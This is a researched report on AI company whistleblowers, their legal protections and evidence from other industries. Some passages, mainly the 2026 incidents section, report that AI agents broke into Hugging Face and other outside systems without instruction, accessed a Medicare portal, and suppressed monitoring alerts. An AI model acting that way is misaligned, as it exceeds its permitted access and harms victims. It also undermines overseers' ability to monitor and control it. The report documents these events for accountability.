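Suppose an engineer in California tells OpenAI's compliance team that a model could kill 30 people, and a week later her manager dismisses her for it. If she had reported a breach of the law, she would have a claim under section 1102.5 even if OpenAI had no policy. But if OpenAI broke no law by releasing the model, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers her report. Dismissing her still breaks OpenAI's own policy, so the policy adds the most protection in cases like this. It is also hardest to enforce in these cases, because she may have to persuade a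 court that the policy was a contract. She could also lose valuable unvested shares.

It could still help her in other ways. If she has a claim under a statute, the company's failure to follow its own procedure could support her argument that its stated reason for dismissing her is false. A company that openly broke its promise might also find it harder to recruit safety researchers.

A company that wanted to be bound could write the promise into its employment contracts and state that it overrides the at-will terms. AIWI is campaigning for something similar, a clear statement that the policy creates rights individuals can enforce. OpenAI's policy contains no such statement. Staff in the EU depend less on the policy because the Whistleblower Directive covers many of their reports.

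### Help from outside the company

The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers have to act in the company's interest. This is sound advice for someone with evidence of securities fraud, who has no protection under the Dodd-Frank Act until she contacts the SEC. It suits AI safety less well, because California's laws protect many internal reports and, if a danger breaks no law, the company may be the only body with clear power to fix it.

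AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even inside the company. A lawyer can work out which laws apply, look for terms that let the company take back shares, and explain how to keep records without breaking the law. AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer AI whistleblowers financial support.

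Some employees first need to know whether they have found a real problem. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The employee and AIWI choose the experts together. A researcher might ask whether a safety test is still valid if the model can often tell that it is being tested. She would not have to name the model or her employer, and the answer could help her decide whether to consult a lawyer or let the matter drop.

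If the answer depends on a confidential detail that the employee withholds, the expert's advice may be too general to use. Sharing the detail would be risky, because OpenAI's policy, for example, treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A very specific question could also identify her company. She can usually speak more freely to her own lawyer, who must keep what she says confidential.

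## AI employees who spoke out, case by case

Few AI employees have publicly accused their companies of anything, so nobody can calculate how often they suffer for it. The seven cases here are among the best known, and most involve OpenAI. Some employees reported a specific fact that outsiders could check, such as the wording of a contract. Others gave opinions about where AI is heading, which deserve attention when they are informed but can't be confirmed with documents.

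### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

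The news site Vox broke the story in May and then published supporting company documents. They included clauses that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had signed papers containing those clauses. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. His signature makes it hard to accept that he didn't know, although he may have signed without reading every clause.

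At the time, the law did little to protect someone who wanted to say that OpenAI was careless but within the law. California restricted contracts that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment, and federal rules protected contact with the SEC. No court decided whether OpenAI could have cancelled the equity.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promise of silence. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company probably acted quickly because the documents left little room for dispute and it could fix the problem just by rewriting a contract.

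Anthropic acknowledged a few weeks later that it had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Meta has been stricter with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025. Transformer describes how the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book. At an event in London months later, she went silent whenever the conversation came close to the subject of Facebook.

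### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality terms were illegal. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) summarises their letter, which Senator Grassley's office obtained. The insiders alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep violations confidential and give up any whistleblower reward.

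The SEC could check these claims by reading the agreements. It has penalised other companies for similar wording under its rule against hindering contact with its staff, without showing that the wording silenced anyone.

OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. That could be true even if the complaint was right, because a broadly worded contract can lead a cautious employee to think she isn't allowed to contact the SEC, whatever the company intended.

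OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, and it published its first reporting policy that October. Because the complainants stayed anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the company retaliated against any of them. The SEC does not appear to have penalised OpenAI, so the alleged violation remains unproven. Grassley introduced his AI whistleblower bill ten months after the complaint. The complaint may have encouraged him, although he had championed whistleblower laws since the 1980s.

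### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter's signatories warned of dangers as severe as human extinction and argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. These were opinions, and the letter came with no documents. But they were right that whistleblower law largely didn't cover reports of dangers that involved no illegal conduct. California later narrowed that gap with SB 53.

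They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
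4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because each employee would have to judge whether the other channels had failed, and the company could not undo a disclosure if the employee judged wrongly. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. A company could therefore reduce the risk of leaks by creating one.

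OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline. There is no sign that the companies punished the named signatories, though nearly all of them had already left the company they were criticising. One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

Companies have since moved some way towards the principles. OpenAI dropped the contract terms that the first principle rules out, and SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, although it doesn't require the channel to reach an independent organisation. OpenAI's current policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth principle.

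### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a California court. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok.

These are one side's allegations, and xAI's account may be quite different. A lawsuit can eventually produce better evidence than a social media post, because each side can demand the other's emails and question witnesses under oath. If they settle first, the public may never see that evidence.

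The case may depend on what he reported. Section 1102.5 would protect him if he reasonably believed biased answers broke anti-discrimination law, but probably not if he only thought Grok was unsafe. SB 53 would help only if he was a covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger and xAI retaliated after the law took effect in January 2026. There is no sign so far that the lawsuit has changed how xAI handles warnings from its staff.

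### Research that companies preferred not to publish

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. The paper described risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise discuss a date for leaving. She also criticised the company in an email to colleagues. Google said it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her.

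Outsiders could check much of the dispute because her email soon leaked and the paper came out in March 2021. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that the paper left out relevant research and that the authors had submitted it too late for a proper internal review. Readers can judge the first criticism, but they cannot tell whether Google would have been as strict with a paper that praised its technology. Reuters later reported that Google had asked other researchers to strike a positive tone in their papers.

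Whistleblower law was little use to Gebru because the paper was about risks rather than breaches of the law. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company later promised to change how it reviewed research, but Gebru did not return. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

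Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Unnamed sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI could do to the economy. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, because the best evidence would be papers that OpenAI never released. An economist who thinks his employer is withholding bad news about jobs also usually has no violation to report.

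### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with the testing organisation METR while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he had warned for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He believes OpenAI fired him for these warnings.

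Both sides accept that the three researchers raised safety concerns and dealt with outside safety organisations. They disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information and whether that was the real reason for their dismissals.

The researchers have little evidence beyond their own accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He denies leaking anything, and according to the researchers' open letter, quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a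 sensitive email. All three deny being the source of a press story about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

OpenAI has kept its evidence private. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Someone leaking secrets might use that setting, but many people with nothing to hide use it too.

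In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suspects that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on a pretext, because it held all three meetings at 2 p.m. and gave each researcher a different reason. He also cites later reporting that the dismissals began with a leak investigation, which could explain the simultaneous meetings just as well.

SB 53 could protect some of what Korbak did. He was probably a covered employee. If he told his managers about a danger that he reasonably believed was catastrophic, and could show that this contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which could hardly meet it with a general reference to a breach of trust. SB 53 is less likely to protect his conversations with METR and Redwood, because they are not among the recipients it lists.

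In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. Such rules would be useful even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, because employees would know what they could be fired for.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi, a blogger critical of the company, quotes reporting that a research leader at OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. He points out that the company would express support whether or not it meant it. Signed contracts with auditors would be more convincing, and OpenAI said it was finalising some. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to explain the dismissals by 13 November.

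### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in posts on X that drew more than 100 million views. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press.

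Colleagues could confirm or deny Coxon's claims about what people say in private, but most of his other claims are judgements and forecasts. He published no documents. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. *Scoop* called him a whistleblower in the headline, which is a loose use of the word because he reported no particular act or incident.

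Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety work for weaknesses, publicly called Coxon "correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. But he wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. He therefore supported Coxon's claim that people building AI sincerely fear it, without agreeing that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) counts two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon.

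Coxon had less to gain financially than many critics or defenders of AI companies. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too.

California's whistleblower laws would probably not have protected either man, because they do not expressly cover public posts. Hubinger took the greater risk, since he still worked at Anthropic, but there is no sign that the company punished him. An Anthropic spokesperson said on 10 September that the company would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of new releases.

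The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports a wider reaction in Congress than earlier warnings had produced, including from some Republicans. Coxon's posts were only part of the cause, since the Hugging Face attack had come to light less than two months before and several lawmakers had already written to OpenAI. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had passed the bill before he posted anything.

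### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered outside systems without instructions to do so. The table shows who first told the public about the main ones.

| Incident | Developer | Who made it public | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | The victim, and then the company | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 3 days and 8 days after the attack ended |
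| Access to the Australian government's Medicare portal | OpenAI | Unclear | In the press by 23 September | Unclear |
| Breaches of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April | Anthropic | The company | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Attack on outside systems during tests | Meta | The company | By late October | Unclear |
| Attack on outside systems during tests | Google | The company | By late October | Unclear |

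The dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report, and the dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's coverage of Anthropic's announcement. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. The Medicare date comes from press reports that advocacy groups cite in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies.

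Companies may be slow to announce such incidents because they are slow to notice them. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

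In Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General counts 80 known incidents. The advocacy groups say companies were reportedly investigating thousands. The two figures may measure different things, and both come from parties that are suing. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

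None of the incidents in the table appears to have become public through a whistleblower, but insiders did reveal that OpenAI had received warnings. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt the exchange. OpenAI says it takes all such concerns seriously.

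Sabin had already reported in August, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. But the employees' emails showed that executives had heard about the weak monitoring and continued anyway. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August.

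OpenAI has since tested its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and Constantin reports that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring. It doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, since a monitor is easier to design for an attack that has already happened.

### Employees who never become cases

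Most AI employees who worry about their company's conduct never appear in the news. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 other people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. If she is right, at least 90% did not sign. Some presumably disagreed with the petition and others may have been afraid to sign it, but there is no way to tell from the number of signatures how many were in each group.

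Public cases also leave out problems that a company fixed when an employee raised them, because that employee has no reason to call a reporter. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in a Transformer article on whistleblowing that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. Press cases will therefore make internal channels look less effective than they are. They may also make retaliation look more or less common than it is, because dismissals attract reporters while private settlements keep them away.

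OpenAI may have so many cases because it treats critics worst, but the number alone doesn't prove this. OpenAI also gets more press attention than most of its competitors, and its former employees have shown others how to speak out.

The same problem affects disputes over political advocacy. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Wiblin, would have overridden most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The text leaked, and he urged Anthropic's staff to tell the company the proposal was bad. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. Its employees may have helped bring about that change by objecting in private, or outside critics may have done it alone.

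## What studies of whistleblowers in other industries found

Studies of whistleblowers in other industries draw on much larger samples than the few AI cases, including thousands of lawsuits and nearly two million reports to company hotlines. Most of these studies are about fraud, but some are about physical danger, which is closer to what worries AI safety staff.

### Thirty well-known cases

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case, mostly from interviews and news reports.

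At least 87% of these whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money was a motive in 27% of cases. Only 13% sought anonymity. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (some records are unclear).

Selecting famous cases distorts the anonymity figure most, because reporters prefer stories about people they can name, and whistleblowers who stay hidden are therefore unlikely to become notable. Beri and Baker accept this and don't conclude that most whistleblowers are happy to be identified. The sample also overrepresents senior people. At least a third were executives, but upper management filed only about 4% of the employee lawsuits in a much larger study of fraud against the American government.

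The figure for money is also hard to interpret because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample therefore can't show how many people would respond to a reward.

Press attention to dismissals could inflate the retaliation figure, as it could for the AI cases. But the larger study found even more retaliation among employees who complained to their company and later sued. The figure from the 30 cases may therefore not be much too high, although people who sue are also an unusual group.

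The whistleblowers' moral motives are probably real. In a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, the main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they stood to gain large sums. Neither that sample nor Beri and Baker's sample of 30 shows that morality separates whistleblowers from their colleagues, because the people who kept quiet may have cared just as much. All 30 of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also got their message out, so their cases can't show why other attempts fail.

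At least 40% of the 30 whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) describe the same doubt among employees more generally, and add that many don't know regulators have whistleblower programmes.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In a larger study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started from the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American companies and were left with 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004, after exclusions that included smaller companies, dismissed cases and small settlements. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins,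 the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Dyck and colleagues argue that this is because an employee may come across a fraud during her normal work, while an outsider has to go looking for it.

Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. This widely cited figure is based on only 17 people. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers concealed their identities, and they may have fared better.

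The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led employees to uncover more fraud. The study's data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work.

### Whether legal protection makes workplaces safer

The best evidence on safety comes from American factories, building sites and other ordinary workplaces. State courts created an exception to at-will employment that barred employers from dismissing someone for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury. Only California had this exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (2022), Johnson, Schwab and Koval compared changes in injury rates between states that had adopted the exception and states that had not yet adopted it.

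The exception reduced injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%. The effect appeared within a year and lasted several years. Companies also complied better with safety regulations, which suggests they made their workplaces safer and did not simply hide more injuries.

Laws that state legislatures passed against retaliation had weaker effects on average, but they reduced injuries more where the penalties were larger. Johnson and colleagues point out that the courts' exception lets employees seek punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay. The $10,000 penalty in California's section 1102.5 looks small by comparison, but California also has the courts' exception, so a dismissed employee there may be able to claim punitive damages too. She would have to show that her dismissal violated a well-established public policy, which could be difficult if no law addresses the danger she reported.

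The study can't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from that of protecting compensation claims. The exception also worked better in unionised workplaces, where workers had help using their rights, and few AI researchers belong to a union.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied what happened after large increases in unemployment benefits, reasoning that losing a job hurts less when benefits are generous. Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

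An earlier abstract of this research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that prevented all whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation because no law achieves that, and the later abstract omits it. The effect is probably in the same direction at AI companies, but its size may differ. Unemployment benefits replace little of an AI researcher's pay, and she may worry more about unvested shares or whether another laboratory would hire her.

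### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower, so a busy hotline does not necessarily indicate widespread misconduct.

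A company whose internal whistleblowing system was used one standard deviation more than average, or more than at roughly five-sixths of other companies, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Over three years, the gaps grew to 6.9% and 20.4%, according to Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018).

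These figures don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of legal trouble. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. NAVEX also paid *Holy Grail*'s writer to write the company's own paper about the study.

Faulty hotlines can also hinder whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, cite a test of 250 companies' hotlines in which 20% had obstacles to reporting, such as wrong phone numbers or broken websites.

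### What happens when the reward goes up

The False Claims Act gives successful whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues used this to test whether rewards matter. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Healthcare could still differ in other ways, such as how easily staff can recognise a false bill.

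Dey and colleagues had a better comparison because they studied rulings that each applied only in certain states, so they could compare courts there with courts elsewhere. Three federal appeals courts made the rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, and each increased what whistleblowers could expect from a False Claims Act case. The 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. The study used 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

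Courts subject to the rulings received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the percentage of cases that settled rose by about 3%. If the extra lawsuits had been worthless, the department would probably have dismissed them quickly and fewer would have settled.

The study also describes what happened to employees who reported to their company before suing. According to their lawsuits, the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases and opened an internal investigation in 6%. It fired the employee in 37%, and only about a fifth of the employees described no retaliation. These are the employees' own accounts, and people whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

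In later years, whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6% (about $6,500 a year) lower than those of similar colleagues. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so they could easily have missed a loss that didn't make someone move house.

Dey and colleagues calculate that a whistleblower's expected reward is about $140,000, by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. Most whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who do get a reward wait four years on average. The expected reward may compensate a hospital clerk for the risk, but it would be too small for an AI researcher who could lose $2 million in unvested shares.

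Rewards may also deter fraud. Dey and colleagues cite Berger and Lee (2019), a study of the Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower provisions, as evidence that whistleblowing deters false accounting. Deterrence is harder to measure than lawsuits because a fraud that nobody commits leaves no record. Researchers have to infer deterrence by comparing companies that a law affects with companies that it doesn't.

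### What the SEC and the Labor Department do with complaints

The SEC runs the best-known American reward programme under the Dodd-Frank Act. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, down from over $255 million to 47 people a year earlier, according to *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*, a summary by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

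In *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026), Constantine Cannon, another such firm, treats the lower award total as a sign that the programme is fading. That may be right, but the number of people who received awards hardly changed, and one award of about $98 million accounted for much of the 2024 total.

A tip is very unlikely to lead to a payment. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* counts 28 orders granting awards that year and 122 denying them, though many of the awards were for tips from earlier years. The number of tips is a poor guide to how many people have something to report. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* notes that two people sent about 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than everyone else combined.

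The Labor Department handles retaliation complaints from many industries, mostly through its workplace safety agency, OSHA. OSHA received more than 4,600 whistleblower complaints in fiscal 2021, according to the insurance publication Carrier Management (2022), which also quotes experts as saying that understaffing can delay investigations for years. NELP's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints* reports that OSHA dismissed more than half of the complaints from the pandemic without investigating them. NELP campaigns for workers' rights, and some of those complaints may have been late or outside OSHA's powers. The pandemic also brought unusual pressure, so OSHA may now dismiss a smaller share of complaints without investigation.

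If such delays continue, being able to go to court after 180 days under Senator Grassley's bill could help an AI employee more than the department's investigation.

### Is it riskier to report inside the company?

People who advise whistleblowers often repeat that over 90% of retaliation cases involve someone who first reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how likely internal reporting is to lead to retaliation, although it sounds like a warning to avoid internal channels.

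Suppose 1,000 employees report problems, 950 to a manager and 50 to a regulator. Employers punish 95 of those who told a manager and 10 of those who told a regulator. About 90% of the people punished had reported internally, but the risk of punishment was 10% for internal reports and 20% for reports to the regulator. The 90% figure can't be used to compare the risks because it excludes people who reported without being punished.

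The available studies don't confirm the figure either. In the False Claims Act cases, 897 of 1,666 employee whistleblowers, or 54%, had reported internally first. Half of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did so. Both samples include whistleblowers who escaped retaliation, so these percentages don't refute the claim.

The share who reported internally first could well be higher among people who suffered retaliation. Courts keep False Claims Act lawsuits secret while the government investigates, usually for about two years, so a company may not know that an employee has gone straight to court and would then have no reason to punish her. Internal reports may therefore be riskier in these cases, but Dey and colleagues give retaliation rates only for people who reported internally first.

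In a similar-sounding statistic, reviews by two whistleblower organisations found that over 90% of complainants had faced reprisals or threats. This figure does measure how often complainants faced retaliation, but it probably overstates the risk for other whistleblowers, because people who have suffered reprisals are more likely to contact such organisations.

### The argument over rewards

A law can try to restore what a whistleblower has lost or pay her enough to make reporting worthwhile. Most whistleblower laws, including SB 53, offer only protection. The case for adding financial rewards is that reinstatement and back pay often come late, if at all, and can't repair a reputation in a small industry. Rodrigues (2022) criticises legislators and scholars for barely considering how many meritless claims society should tolerate in return for valid ones.

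Experiments generally find that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier that reached this conclusion, and Dey and colleagues mention similar results among internal auditors and business students. A student in an experiment isn't risking her career, so these studies are better evidence that money matters than of how much a real whistleblower would need.

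Critics worry most about false reports. The False Claims Act evidence is fairly reassuring, because higher rewards brought more settlements as well as more lawsuits. Dyck and colleagues also found that a lower proportion of shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. But fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits with available court records ended in a settlement, so companies and officials still spend a lot of time on cases that don't produce one. At the SEC, between 30 and 50 staff have had to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

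Dey and colleagues also tested the worry that rewards lead employees to skip internal channels, leaving companies no chance to fix the problem. They found no significant change in the share of employees who reported internally first, and their estimate makes a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. But the rulings only increased an existing reward. Introducing one at a company whose staff have never had one could have a larger effect.

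Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine may also tempt them to wait, because a longer fraud may produce a larger fine. The False Claims Act counters this by barring a lawsuit that repeats one already filed, so a whistleblower who waits may lose the reward to a colleague who files first.

Money could also weaken the moral motives that seem common among whistleblowers, though the experimental evidence on this is mixed. Beri and Baker still favour rewards for AI whistleblowers, and suggest paying a larger share than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless the fines are very large.

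### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Whistleblower rewards suit fraud against the government unusually well, because the fraud breaks a law and involves money that can be shared with the whistleblower. They are harder to apply to an AI danger that breaks no law, since it doesn't produce a sum to share.

Rewards might not work well even for reporting illegal conduct. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people with such prospects would risk them for $300,000, although a junior tester might. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards.

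The quality of a safety report is also harder to judge than that of a fraud report. Investigators can usually establish whether a company billed the government for work it never did. But if an engineer correctly warns that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, no disaster will happen 49 times out of 50, and her warning will look like a false alarm. Officials would have to judge her report by the evidence she had at the time, such as a failed test, rather than by the outcome. They would have no equivalent of the settlement rate that Dey and colleagues used to check whether higher rewards attracted worse reports.

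Protection from retaliation depends less on a fine, and the fall in workplace injuries suggests that such protection can prevent harm. But OSHA could inspect the workplaces in that study and enforce detailed safety rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) notes that employees prompt more than half of OSHA's inspections. An AI employee in California who reports a danger that breaks no law has no agency with a clear mandate to act on it. Her company might still fix the problem to avoid a scandal, but the injury study can't show how often that would happen.

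For dangers that break no law, the research on unemployment benefits suggests a better option than paying whistleblowers a share of a fine. A public or charitable fund could replace part of the income and equity they lose after making a reasonable safety report. The fund would have to decide which reports were reasonable, but it wouldn't need to prove a crime or wait for a disaster. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's grants already do something like this on a small scale. Replacing a senior researcher's shares would cost far more, so a fund would probably have to cap its payments and would help junior staff most.

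## Tracing AI political money through public records

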